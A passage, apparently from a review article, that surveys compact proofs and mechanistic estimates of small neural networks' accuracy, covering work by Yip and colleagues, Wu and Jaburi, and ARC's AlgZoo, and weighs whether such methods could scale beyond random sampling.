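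For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main model, the proven limits on the error are 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. The limits are informative, but 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. The method also worked on other models. Yip and colleagues trained 151, and in 100 of them all the neurons had matching input and output frequencies, as the explanation requires. In 82% of the frequency groups in those models, the actual errors were below 10%. The median proven limit for these groups was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

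These figures bound the error in part of the MLP's output. Yip and colleagues don't turn them into a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and the compounding problem remains in another form. The sum is too large where the rectangles are packed too densely and too small in a neighbouring stretch where they are too sparse. The two errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

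Unlike the work on maximum models, this project produced a new finding about the mechanism. The neurons' main frequencies give a weak answer for some values of $a-b$. Yip and colleagues found that about 84% of the neurons also respond at twice their main frequency, and that this second response strengthens the correct answer in exactly those cases. This second response explains why the model's logits had looked like the output of a different algorithm.

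### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether bounds can separate good explanations from bad ones. Its networks have one hidden layer and no attention. Each network takes a pair of permutations of five objects and should output the permutation that results from combining them. There are 120 permutations, so a computer can check all 14,400 pairs.

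Two earlier groups of researchers had proposed different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues developed a third, which includes parts of both, and turned it into a proof. Their program uses a trained network's weights to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this idealised network is symmetric, the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong answer's by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to find it. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be correct.

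The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Of the 100 networks, 45% received an accuracy bound of at least 95%, but the mean bound was 50.4% because most of the others received a bound of about zero. The failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to find structure that their explanation had left out. They inspected the networks and found that 45% didn't fit the explanation. The other 55% had a mean bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire overall mean.

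Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on one of the earlier explanations, but its lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. Previous researchers had tested that explanation by changing parts of the network and observing the effect, and had found nothing against it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation can't be right and got similar results, so the proofs were the more demanding test in this case. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues caution that a bound of zero is weak evidence against one, because whoever writes the proof may assume an unnecessarily bad worst case.

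Errors mostly don't compound here because they pass through only one hidden layer, so the result doesn't show how to control compounding in a deeper network. The time saved is also modest, although it should grow with the number of permutations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs more generally for judging explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. The evidence so far comes from a small group of researchers, since Jason Gross is an author of the max-of-K paper and both follow-ups.

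### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on "mechanistic estimates", which predict a model's accuracy from its weights without running the model on sample inputs. These estimates aren't guaranteed to hold in the worst case, so they can allow errors to cancel. ARC compares them with random sampling to see which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computation.

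ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a small set of neurons at each step.

| Parameters | List length | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | needs far less computation |
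| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no adequate estimate yet |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The difference between the 10-parameter model's two logits has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with coefficients that change between six regions of the plane. In four regions, the model is always correct. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, so the line where the model switches its answer is tilted slightly away from $x_0 = x_1$. The model is wrong only between these two lines. For the inputs ARC uses, that gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

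ARC handled the 32-parameter model in a similar way, using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. For the 432-parameter model there are far too many regions to check one by one. ARC found that some of its neurons store the largest number so far, and that others store the largest number with one position left out. They compute these maxima with the identity

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b,$$

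so this model compares numbers inside its neurons, without any attention.

ARC used the idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But ARC has explained only 5 of the trained model's 16 neurons this way, and only approximately. The analysis doesn't account for the approximation errors, which are larger for the more complex neurons. So dropping the guarantee has not solved the compounding problem, even in a model with 432 parameters. ARC has made this model a public challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on most of its larger models.

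ARC has since turned to theory. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on its work, describes a move to MLPs with random weights and to the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that uses the model's structure can do at least as well with the same computation. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director calls the wider plan "an ambitious bet".

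### Could the method scale?

The best argument that these proofs could scale is that the computation they require needn't grow with the number of possible inputs. The cubic program, for example, still runs quickly on lists of 20. Gross and colleagues think their argument about pure sequences would apply to other tasks where a model retrieves one element from its input. They also think that whether proofs can reach large models depends mostly on whether interpretability can, because what blocks a proof is usually something nobody understands about the network.

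As far as this line of work shows, nobody has yet published a compact proof of accuracy for a transformer with more than one layer, or for one with both learned attention and an MLP. The existing proofs also took a lot of work to devise. Gross and colleagues point out that people have formally verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer.

Random sampling is also hard to beat if one only wants to know a model's average accuracy. The cubic proof takes about as much computation as running a max-of-4 model on 480 random lists. If the model got them all right, one could be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99.4%, while the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

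A proof is more useful when failures are very rare or someone may choose the inputs deliberately. Sampling 480 lists reveals little about a failure that occurs once in a million lists, and nothing about which inputs an attacker would pick. The cubic proof identifies groups of lists on which the model is certain to be right, apart from rounding errors. For a large language model, such a guarantee would also need a precise definition of a correct answer, which is easy for a maximum but not for most of what people ask these models to do.
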